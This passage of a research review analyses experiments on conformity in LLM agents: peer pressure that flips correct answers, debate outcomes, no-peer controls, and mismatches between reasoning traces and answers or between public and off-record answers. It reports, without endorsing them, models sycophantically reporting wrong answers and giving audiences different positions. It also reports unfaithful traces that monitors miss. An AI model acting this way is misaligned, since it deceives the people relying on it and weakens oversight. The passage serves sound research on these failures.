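*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark that measures conformity to both correct and wrong answers. Its 3,299 multiple-choice questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model answers alone, then after six scripted peers who all give the correct answer, and then after six who all give a wrong one. The table shows seven of the twelve models tested, with all figures in percent.

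| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy, six right peers | Accuracy, six wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers | Right answers lost to wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 52.9 | 99.3 | 2.8 | 98.5 | 95.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 62.4 | 90.4 | 26.7 | 79.4 | 60.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.0 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 32.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 64.1 | 45.4 | 73.7 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 69.1 | 85.2 | 51.6 | 56.1 | 28.9 |
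| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 84.9 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 74.1 | 75.1 | 71.6 | 29.0 | 10.0 |

Qwen2-7B follows the group almost every time. In eleven of the twelve models, the share of wrong answers corrected when peers were right was larger than the share of right answers changed to wrong ones when peers were wrong. In Llama3.1-8B, the second share was larger by three percentage points.

Llama3.1-70B looks the most independent in the last two columns, but its accuracy fell when its peers were right and rose when they were wrong. The figures imply that it abandoned about 36% of its correct answers after six peers had endorsed them. On a yes-or-no task about following directions, it scored 57.7% alone, 8.3% with right peers and 96.7% with wrong ones, so it mostly chose the opposite of the group's answer. BenchForm's conformity rates miss this because they count only corrections when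 the peers are right and only losses when the peers are wrong. Counting both corrections and losses in each condition would have revealed it.

In two further tests, the peers answer earlier questions before the one being measured. In the Trust test, they answer several earlier questions correctly and then give a wrong answer. GPT-4o lost 37.9% of its correct answers in this test, compared with 24.4% when there were no earlier questions. In the Doubt test, the peers are wrong on the earlier questions and then right. Weng and colleagues also report the share of correct answers lost here as a conformity rate, and it reached 73.5% for Llama3.1-70B. But an agent that gives up a correct answer shared by all its peers is disagreeing with them, which is the opposite of conformity.

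Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues showed the model its first answer, so a "change" in these experiments is a difference between two fresh attempts. Weng and colleagues ran the OpenAI models at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Some answers would have differed on a second attempt even without peers, and BenchForm doesn't measure how many.

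### Live debates

Scripted peers let researchers control what the agent sees, but their answers may be nothing like those of real agents. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) instead recorded debates among three models of very different ability: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested all ten possible groups of three agents on common sense (CommonsenseQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K). They compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds in which the agents exchanged answers and reasoning. Each figure is an average over five samples of 100 questions.

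| Group | Common sense: before → after | General knowledge: before → after | School maths: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
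| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across all ten groups, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every comparison on common sense. Many of the changes are small compared with the variation between samples, but drops of 7 to 12 points are hard to attribute to that variation. Even when debate raises a group's accuracy, the group can still do worse than a single model. The group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on general knowledge but still scored 19 points below GPT-4o-mini working alone.

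Wynn and colleagues also found that more individual changes went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and that an agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. They then tried to discourage sycophancy by telling the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers and should maximize it. This prompt didn't reduce harmful changes and in many cases increased them, whereas paying people for accuracy reduced conformity in Franzen and Mader's experiment. The agents received no actual reward, so the result is evidence about the effect of the instruction, not of real incentives.

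The sorted changes are weaker evidence of peer pressure than they look. The counts depend on how many agents started out right, as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates. Wynn and colleagues also didn't ask the agents to reconsider alone, so they can't tell how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

### How many changes happen without peers

Hao and colleagues added the missing no-peer control. Five GPT-4o agents separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, and the researchers followed up on the questions where the agents disagreed. They excluded eight of these for missing data, leaving 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs (one agent's answers to one question).

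Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from the same first answer. One call showed the agent only its own first answer, one added the four peers' answers, and one added both the peers' answers and their reasoning. All three ended with the same request to reconsider. Without peer information, agents changed their answers in 37.0% of pairs. This rose to 46.8% when they saw the peers' answers and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning.

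In 1,342 of the 2,436 pairs where the agent changed its answer in the second condition, it also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Without this control, all 2,436 changes would have been attributed to the peers. Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer in the control and switched to a peer's answer when it saw one.

| What the agent did | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
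|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed with no peer present | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Kept its answer alone, adopted a peer's after seeing the answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Kept its answer in both cases, adopted a peer's after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 | | | |

Of the 3,277 pairs that were stable in the control, 960 (29.3%) showed conformity. These changes were slightly more likely to correct a wrong answer than to replace a correct one with a wrong one, and about a third replaced one wrong answer with another.

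One control call can't establish that an agent's answer is stable. Suppose agents ignored their peers and changed their answers at random 20% of the time. In the control, 80% of them would appear stable, and a fifth of those would then change their answers in the next call. Some would switch to a peer's answer by chance, especially since copies of one model tend to consider the same alternatives, and would be wrongly counted as conforming. Hao and colleagues also note the opposite error, in which an agent that happens to change its answer in the control can't count as conforming, even if its peers would have swayed it.

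In 1,094 pairs, the agent changed its answer after seeing its peers' answers but not when alone. In 581, it changed its answer only when alone. If the peers had no effect, these counts should be about equal. The excess of 513 is about 10% of all pairs, so peers clearly caused some extra changes. But the excess is a net figure, because seeing peers agree with them may have persuaded some agents to keep answers they would otherwise have changed. These counts give only a rough estimate of the peers' effect, and repeating the control several times for each agent would give a better one.

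The control must also use the same wording as the peer condition. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider" it. If only the peer condition used the word "reconsider", the extra changes would look like peer influence.

Models differ widely in how often they change their answers in the control condition, where they don't see peers' answers. On MMLU-Pro questions where its own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers in the control, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so subtracting the control rate from the peer rate would give a negative estimate of peer influence. Among its few stable answers, however, it adopted a peer's answer about 39% of the time, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The raw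 change rate, the difference from the control and the adoption rate among stable answers can therefore lead to three different conclusions about the same model.

The control should also use the same model as the panel. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares a panel's labels with those of a single reference model. Where the labels differed, the panel was right 54.3% of the time on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third. Several apparent gains and losses changed sign when a different reference model supplied the baseline.

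### Counting opportunities

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, 295 of the 1,466 stable agents that started out right made harmful adoptions (20.1%), and 349 of the 1,811 that started out wrong made beneficial ones (19.3%). Beneficial adoptions were more numerous only because more of the stable agents started out wrong.

It returns when the rates account for whether an agent had a peer to follow. On a question where the agents disagree, every agent with the right answer has at least one wrong peer. But 891 of the 1,811 wrong agents had no correct peer. Of the 920 that had one, 37.9% adopted the correct answer.

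This comparison still isn't quite fair, because more than half of the right agents shared their first answer with three of their four peers, while only 29% of these wrong agents did. The next table therefore groups the agents by how many peers shared their first answer and gives the percentage in each group that made each kind of adoption.

| Peers sharing the first answer | Harmful, answers only | Beneficial, answers only | Harmful, with reasoning | Beneficial, with reasoning |
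|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 34.0 | 24.9 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 14.8 |

When GPT-4o sees only its peers' answers, the rates adjusted to the same mix of support are 33.1% for beneficial adoption and 24.4% for harmful adoption. When it also sees their reasoning, the rates are 40.4% and 32.1%. GPT-4o therefore seems to respond somewhat more readily to a correct peer than to a wrong one, at least when another agent shares its first answer. Hao and colleagues found at least as many beneficial as harmful adoptions in all eight combinations of model and benchmark they tested, but only the main experiment is large enough to rule out an even split.

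### What happens to the group's answer

Better individual answers don't necessarily produce a better vote. On the questions where the agents disagreed, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% initially to 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% when they read their peers' reasoning. Over all 4,900 questions, majority-vote accuracy was exactly the same whether agents reconsidered alone or read their peers' reasoning.

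| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Isolated reconsideration, then vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers, then vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Replacing isolated reconsideration with the full exchange changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, and used 57% more tokens. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is −0.59 to +0.59 points, so a large benefit is unlikely for this model and one-round debate.

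More agreement can also mean more shared errors, as in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's comparison. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares debating agents with the same agents reflecting alone. Qwen agents reached 99.3% agreement after debate and 83.6% after reflecting alone, but they also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate (13.7% compared with 8.8%).

Hao and colleagues tested whether warning the agents most likely to conform would improve accuracy, and found no detectable gain. They built a model that predicts fairly well from the first round of answers which agents will adopt a peer's answer, using features such as the size of the largest group of peers with a different answer. They gave the 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer an extra instruction to change their own only if they could identify a concrete reason why it was wrong. Among these agents, harmful adoptions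 fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial ones by 2.1 and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.0.

The same instruction worked much better when Hao and colleagues used the answer key to select agents that were right and had kept their answer in the control. Among the fifth of these at highest risk of harmful adoption, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. A deployed system has no answer key. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that a change is harmful only if the first answer was right, so blocking harmful changes while allowing beneficial ones requires knowing which first answers were right. Hu measured how well six families of models could identify these answers using signals such as stated confidence and the probabilities of the words they produced. The best signal was useful but far less reliable than an answer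 key. It ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 64% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Hao and colleagues about which peers have more influence. They asked four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them scripted answers from six peers and asked again, with their first answers still visible. Either all six peers were right, all six were wrong, or three were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

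The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers' answers were mixed and 62.9% when the peers were all wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers' answers were mixed and 51.5% when the peers were all right. Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it.

Much of this gap comes from the baseline. In the mixed group, the right answer already leads with three of the six votes, so making all the peers right only doubles its support. Making them all wrong is a much bigger change, because it removes those three votes and raises one wrong answer from at most one vote to six. The increases of 47.3 and 18.8 points therefore don't come from equal amounts of pressure. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are closer together.

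A neutral baseline would have been better. The closest condition in the experiment had six peers who all said they were unsure, and the models then changed 25.3% of their answers. Qu and colleagues don't divide these changes into harmful and beneficial ones, so we can't tell how much a unanimous group adds to each kind. The results for individual models, in percent, suggest that the amount would vary a lot between models.

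| Model | Right answers lost: mixed → all wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed → all right | Any change, six unsure peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 → 95.5 | 55.6 → 98.2 | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 → 61.3 | 24.4 → 39.9 | 44.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 → 18.4 | 3.2 → 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 → 79.6 | 44.0 → 59.0 | 44.0 |
| All four | 15.6 → 62.9 | 32.7 → 51.5 | 25.3 |

Qwen follows a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group is right or wrong. It looks easier to mislead only because of the baselines. The other three models do have higher rates of harmful change, but Mistral and Llama change many answers even when no peer offers an answer, so some of their changes are probably not much influenced by the group's view.

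The experiments also differ in several other ways that could affect the comparison.

| | Hao and colleagues | Qu and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | Four agents' real answers | Six scripted answers | Six scripted answers |
| Unanimity | Varies | Unanimous, compared with mixed | Unanimous |
| Peers who can share the first answer | 0 to 3 | None when a unanimous group disagrees | None when the group disagrees |
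| Agent sees its first answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| No-peer control | Yes | No | No |
| Models in the comparison | Mainly GPT-4o | Four with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Twelve, from 7 billion parameters up |
| Stronger direction | Beneficial, if a right peer is available | Harmful | Beneficial in 11 of 12 models |

Whether any peer supports an agent's first answer explains part of the disagreement. When GPT-4o agents faced a group that unanimously disagreed with them, Hao and colleagues also found more harmful adoption than beneficial adoption, 68.4% compared with 60.1%. These rates come from only 98 and 178 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance. With reasoning, the gap is 20 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Beneficial adoption becomes more common than harmful adoption when even one peer shares the agent's answer, as is the case for most agents in a real disagreement.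 A test with unanimous peers therefore measures agents when they are most vulnerable, a situation that is uncommon among copies of the same model.

This can't be the whole explanation, since BenchForm's peers are also unanimous and usually do more good than harm. Gemma-2-9B appears in both experiments. In BenchForm it corrected 79.4% of its wrong answers and lost 60.9% of its right ones, while Qu and colleagues measured 5.0% and 18.4%. Perhaps a model is less likely to change its first answer when it can see that answer. But Llama-3.1-8B had much higher rates in Qu and colleagues' experiment than in BenchForm. The questions and prompts also differ, and Weng and colleagues used compressed versions of the open models, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

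Question difficulty complicates all three experiments. The questions models get wrong tend to be harder, which could make models less certain of those answers and more likely to follow a correct peer. But some wrong answers come from a firm misconception, and a peer who gives only an answer letter offers no reason to abandon it. Which effect is stronger will depend on the model and the test. The evidence supports Qu and colleagues' warning that a unanimous wrong group can do great damage, but not a general rule that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

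### Authority labels

Qu and colleagues also tested whether a title makes a peer more influential. They gave one of the six peers a title such as "team leader" or "research director", without changing anyone's answer. In the mixed group, the title raised the share of right answers lost from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the share of wrong answers corrected from 32.7% to 30.4%. With unanimous peers, it raised both rates by 2 to 3 percentage points. The title's effect was modest and much smaller than that of unanimity.

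A second test seems to show a much stronger effect. Qu and colleagues gave titles to between one and five of the six peers. The titled peers all supported one answer, and the others all supported the opposing one. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models became about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer when it was right, and about 28 points more likely when it was wrong.

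The similar increases suggest that the models didn't distinguish good endorsements from bad ones. But each additional title also moved one vote to the endorsed answer, which lost five to one when one peer had a title and won five to one when five did. Much of the increase may therefore come from the size of the majority, which would have had an effect without any titles. A developer could separate the two effects by keeping the peers' answers fixed and changing only who has a title.

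## Comparing an agent's reasoning with its final answer

When an agent switches from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one, the peer's message may have convinced it, or it may have worked out the correct answer again and reported the peer's anyway, as some of Asch's subjects did. The final answer is the same in both cases. An auditor or synthesiser that reads the agent's reasoning may be able to recover the correct answer, but only if it still appears there.

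Researchers have looked for a hidden correct answer in a model's reasoning trace (the steps it writes before its final answer), its off-record answers, and its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text).

| Method | What it compares | What a mismatch can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the trace | The written steps and the final answer | The agent wrote the steps to one answer and gave another | Whether the written steps influenced either answer |
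| Asking off the record | An answer that peers will see and one that they won't | The answer depends on who will read it | Whether either answer is what the agent "really" concluded |
| Examining activations | The network's state with and without peers' messages | Where in the network the messages change the answer | Whether the correct answer survives somewhere else |

### A lookup task with a planted wrong answer

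In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) built a task in which a model has to find an identifier by linking three facts. One fact might connect a login session to a token, and the next might connect that token to a reference signature. The facts are scattered among about 500 tokens of random log entries. Each prompt also contains a decoy, a wrong identifier presented as an unverified preliminary guess.

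The peers exist only in the prompt, which describes one or more named auditors who will check the model's output and correct its errors. With two, three or five auditors, but not with one, the prompt also includes the claim that they have unanimously agreed on the decoy.

Shehata and Li tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with 25 line-ups of auditors. They used 100 background texts from each of three benchmarks, which gave 22,500 responses. They counted a response as correct if it contained the right identifier and didn't conclude with the decoy. The table gives accuracy in percent, from the September 2026 version of the paper.

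| Background text | Model | No auditors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 | 76 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.4 | 100 | 96 | 43 | 50 | 53 |
| Multi-Challenge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Multi-Challenge | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87 | 83 | 59 | 75 | 76 |
| Multi-Challenge | GPT-5.4 | 98 | 25 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
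| SWE-bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SWE-bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 | 95 |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.4 | 100 | 97 | 23 | 30 | 37 |

The benchmarks supply only the background. In the SWE-bench rows, for example, the prompt includes a software problem report, but the model still has to find an identifier rather than fix any code.

Without auditors, no model adopted the decoy, a wrong identifier, in more than 2% of responses, so the decoy alone did little harm. With two auditors and SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 adopted it 74% of the time. Claude adopted it once in 7,500 responses. Claude scored perfectly on two backgrounds, where the task may have been too easy to show a small effect. On Multi-Challenge, its accuracy had room to fall but stayed within two points of where it started.

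A model's accuracy can fall even when it doesn't defer to anyone. On Multi-Challenge, the share of responses in which GPT-5.4 reported the right identifier fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt mentioned a single auditor who had endorsed nothing. It adopted the suggested decoy in only 7% of those responses and ignored it in 86%.

Shehata and Li conclude that GPT-5.4 reaches its limit at two auditors and that developers should use fewer. But two auditors is also when the prompt first includes a claim of consensus. Shehata and Li didn't test one auditor who endorses the decoy, or several who endorse nothing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of auditors from the effect of the claim that they agree. The later results make the claim the more likely cause, since GPT-5.4's accuracy on SWE-bench rose from 23% to 37% as the number of auditors grew from two to five.

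The same problem affects the paper's "Sovereignty Decay Law", which models accuracy as

*S* = *S*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>−(*H*/γ)*L*</sup>.

Here *S*<sub>0</sub> is accuracy without auditors, *H* is the difficulty of the task, γ is the model's resistance to pressure, and *L* is the total pressure from the auditors. Each auditor adds a positive amount to *L*, which depends on its position in the list, its authority and whether it belongs to the same model family as the agent. Adding more auditors of the same kind should therefore always lower accuracy. But GPT-5.4's accuracy on SWE-bench rose from 35% with three Claude auditors to 47% with five, and from 40% with three Gemini auditors to 48% with five. Each figure rests on 100 responses, so the increases could be due to chance, but they don't support the law. Shehata and Li chose the exponential form for its convenient properties and say that the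 data don't rule out other forms.

### The order and family of the auditors

Changing the order of the auditors' names sometimes had a large effect. With GAIA text and two auditors, GPT-5.4 scored 37% when the prompt listed Claude first and 61% when it listed GPT first. The difference remains statistically significant after correction for the 18 pairs Shehata and Li compared.

In groups of three, moving the odd auditor out from first to second place changed accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points, but the effect depended on whose name came first. Line-ups that started with Claude lowered accuracy by an average of 11.5 points relative to the alternative order, while those that started with Gemini or GPT raised it by 8.8 and 4.7 points. Shehata and Li attribute this to Claude's greater authority and recommend listing high-authority auditors last. Their test only named the auditors in a prompt,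 so the advice may not apply to a pipeline in which auditors write real reviews. Varying the order in any test is safer, since a single fixed order could have moved GPT-5.4's score by 24 points.

Shehata and Li also report that auditors from the agent's own model family do more damage than auditors from other families. The results with five auditors of one kind, in percent, support this for Gemini but not for GPT-5.4.

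| Agent | Five auditors | GAIA | Multi-Challenge | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini | 64 | 65 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude | 77 | 72 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT | 80 | 86 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT | 62 | 10 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | Claude | 43 | 5 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemini | 77 | 10 | 48 |

Gemini did worst with auditors from its own family on all three backgrounds. GPT-5.4 did worst with its own family only on SWE-bench, and on GAIA it did worse with Claude auditors than with GPT auditors. These results don't show that mixing model families generally reduces deference, though it may still be a good way to avoid shared errors.

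### The gap between trace and answer

Shehata and Li claim that models often work out the right identifier and then report the decoy to please the group. To test this, they had a model from a different company score each trace, without showing it how many auditors the prompt had mentioned. A trace scored 1 if it cited none of the three facts and 5 if it cited all of them. They divided the average score by 5 to get what they call internal validity, then subtracted accuracy from it.

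For GPT-5.4 with SWE-bench text and two auditors, the average score was 3.40 out of 5, which gives an internal validity of 0.68. Accuracy was 0.23, so the gap between internal validity and accuracy was 0.45. The gap reached 0.50 when the prompt listed Claude before GPT.

The gap reflects a real effect, since the claim of consensus reduced accuracy much more than it reduced the citing of facts. Without auditors, the same model scored 4.94 on the same background and was always right, so the gap was about zero. But for several reasons, the gap doesn't show that the model had the right answer 68% of the time.

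Part of the gap comes from the scale. Since the lowest score for a trace is 1, a trace with no facts still has an internal validity of 0.2. If a trace with no facts counted as 0 and one with all three counted as 1, the average would be (3.40 − 1)/4 = 0.60 and the gap would fall to 0.37.

The average also doesn't show how many derivations were complete. It would be 3.40 if 60% of the traces cited all three facts and 40% cited none, and then at least 37% of the responses would combine a full set of facts with an incorrect answer. But it could also be 3.40 if every trace cited some of the facts and none cited all three, and a model can't derive the identifier without all three. Shehata and Li could settle this by counting the responses that contain the right identifier but conclude with the decoy. They already check both conditions when they score accuracy, but they don't report how often the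 two occur together.

Another of the judge's scores is some evidence against deliberate misreporting. It measured whether the trace identified the conflict between the facts and the decoy, from 1 for missing it entirely to 5 for naming it and refuting the decoy. The score fell from 4.84 without auditors to 1.63 with two, so a typical trace with two auditors cited some of the facts but didn't point out that they contradicted the decoy. An agent hiding the right answer might write such a trace, but so might one that collected the facts and never worked out what they implied. Shehata and Li's claim that the model "sycophantically lies" therefore goes further than their scores support.

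### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

On GAIA text without auditors, GPT-5.4 found the right identifier every time, but its traces scored only 1.07 for citing facts. Internal validity was 0.21 and accuracy was 1.00, a gap of −0.79. Results on Multi-Challenge were similar, with a score of 1.05 for citing facts and 98% accuracy. The model can't have guessed the identifiers, so it must have linked the facts without writing the links down.

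This bears on the faithfulness of traces, meaning how well the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Here, most of the necessary steps were missing from the text even when the model was under no pressure. Shehata and Li accept that on GAIA their score measures how much reasoning the model writes out, and they advise people who monitor traces to measure a baseline without peers for each kind of task. A missing fact is informative on SWE-bench, where GPT-5.4 normally cites all the facts, but not on GAIA.

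A trace can also contain steps that had little influence on the answer. If a response cites all three facts and then gives the decoy, the facts didn't decide the answer. In live policy debates by Prasad and Nguyen (2025), models' private scratchpads sometimes contradicted the confidence ratings they gave in public, as *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) reports.

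These two kinds of unfaithfulness affect a monitor differently. A monitor that flags answers that don't follow from the trace will miss a model that reasons without writing its reasoning down, since the trace has no conclusion for the answer to contradict. A trace with a correct derivation is more useful, because another agent can check the derivation whether or not it influenced the first agent's answer. A developer can therefore use the arguments in a trace to recover lost answers without assuming that the trace records how the model reached its answer.

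Where a model allows it, a developer can edit a trace to test whether it influences the answer. In the lookup task, the developer would change one cited fact so that the chain leads to a different identifier, then let the model continue from the edited text. If the answer usually changes to match, the written steps influence it. If the answer stays the same, it was probably based on something else, such as the original facts in the prompt or the claim about the auditors.

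### Asking off the record

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues compared what an agent tells its peer with what it writes when the prompt promises confidentiality. Two agents running on the same model discussed one decision for five rounds: whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Their roles gave them reasons to favour opposite sides. On each turn, an agent gave an off-record answer and a public one, both based on the same discussion so far, and only the public answer was added to the discussion. Each answer began with one of two options, which made disagreements easy to count.

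The experiment covered ten models and 750 discussions. With no added context, the public and off-record choices of the agent under study differed on 2.8% of turns. They differed on 39.9% of turns when the prompt mentioned a past favour or a future dependence that gave this agent a reason not to disagree openly. When the added context instead supported the position that suited the agent's role, they differed on only 0.5%. Neither longer prompts nor the promise of confidentiality can explain the increase, because both were also present when the difference stayed small.

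The standard error for the 39.9% is 1.3 points, which is probably too small. It matches the standard error for 1,500 independent turns, but each discussion contributed five turns with a shared history. The increase is still far too large to be due to chance.

The results varied greatly between models. The table shows the results for five models when the prompt mentioned a future dependence, as percentages of turns.

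| Model | Agreed with the other agent in public | Agreed off the record | The two choices differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3 | 6.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7 | 26.7 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to give in publicly and dissent in private. But a difference of zero between an agent's public and private answers doesn't mean that it resisted pressure. Without the added context, Flash-Lite agreed with the other agent on 12.0% of turns in public and 10.7% off the record. With the context, both figures rose to 33.3%. Pressure seems to have changed both answers, and comparing them can't detect that. A mismatch isn't always hidden dissent, since DeepSeek agreed with the other agent more often off the record than in public. Studies using this method should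 report both answers and the direction of the difference.

In some off-record answers, agents gave a reason for the mismatch. In a discussion about a promotion, an agent wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still found the evidence for promotion insufficient. This resembles the normative influence that Deutsch and Gerard described in people. However, a model trained on many accounts of office politics can produce the explanation a person in that position would give in private, whether or not it describes how the model chose its public answer.

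Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat off-record answers as a second kind of output and don't claim that they reveal the model's beliefs. The experiment shows that many models give different answers to different audiences, even without instructions to please anyone. This is a practical problem for any system that relies on agents to disagree openly.

### Earlier experiments with private answers

An earlier study also questioned agents in private. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo agents different nationalities and asked them about international relations before, during and after a group discussion. Some agents expressed a different view during the discussion but returned to their first opinion in private, which Baltaji and colleagues interpret as conformity.

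Their results also show how unstable such answers can be. In groups where one agent disagreed with the other four, 46.5% of the lone dissenters gave their original opinion again after a debate. On average, 43% of the opinions these agents had expressed during the debate were different. In groups where all five agents started with the same opinion, the corresponding figure was 71%, with no opposing majority to conform to. After debates, 15.6% of private answers matched neither the agent's first opinion nor anything any agent had said. Returning to an earlier answer is therefore weak evidence of conformity without a control in which the agent has no peers.

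*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports much higher rates of public conformity in a larger experiment. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 of 20 agents privately opposed a policy and four supported it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents failed to express opposition in the group discussion. However, the prompts assigned the private opinions, falsely described the opponents as being in the minority, and described them as wanting "to fit in and not be the difficult one". The measure also counted neutral statements as conformity. Without the false claim and the instruction to fit in, the rates were still 52% to 92%. The experiment shows that models often fail to voice a view that a prompt has given them, but it doesn't test whether they abandon answers they worked out themselves.

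None of these three experiments used questions with correct answers. To test whether agents hide correct answers, a developer could ask a factual question privately before a debate, publicly during it, and off the record afterwards. Repeating the off-record question in several separate calls, and running the no-peer control, would show how many of the differences between answers are ordinary variation.

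### Replacing activations

Researchers can study a model's activations instead of relying on what it writes, but only if they have access to its internal computations. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, used activations to study how peers' messages change an answer inside Llama-3.1-8B. They selected 400 multiple-choice humanities questions for which the model, working alone, gave the correct option a probability above 80%. They added messages in which three other models argued for the same wrong option. The prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", so the model had to choose a letter immediately, without writing any reasoning.

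The model processes text in 32 successive layers, each of which updates the activations. The main method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the question without peers and save the activations at one layer, at the position just before the answer.
2. Run the question again with the peers' messages.
3. During this second run, replace the activations at the same layer and position with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue from there.
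4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns to the correct answer, then repeat the procedure for other layers.

The peers' messages lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.764. Replacing activations at layers 10 to 12 had no measurable effect. Replacing them restored 0.289 of the lost probability at layer 14, 0.668 at layer 16, and almost all of it from layer 18 on. The messages therefore affect the answer mainly between layers 14 and 18. Mistral-7B showed nearly the same pattern.

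The saved activations come from the run without peers, in which the model was about to answer correctly, so inserting them at a late layer largely inserts the correct answer. The method shows where the two runs diverge, but it does not show that the run with peers still contains the right answer.

Other tests by Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that the model mostly doesn't settle on the correct answer and then override it, at least at the position they examined. They trained a simple classifier to read the correct letter from the activations in runs without peers. At the final layer of runs with peers, it identified the correct letter only 18.75% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing, and the activations pointed towards the wrong answer. Even without peers, such classifiers were right only about 40% of the time at layer 14 and about 80% at layer 19. The correct answer becomes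 readable in roughly the same layers where the peers' messages take effect, which suggests that the messages change the answer while it is forming.

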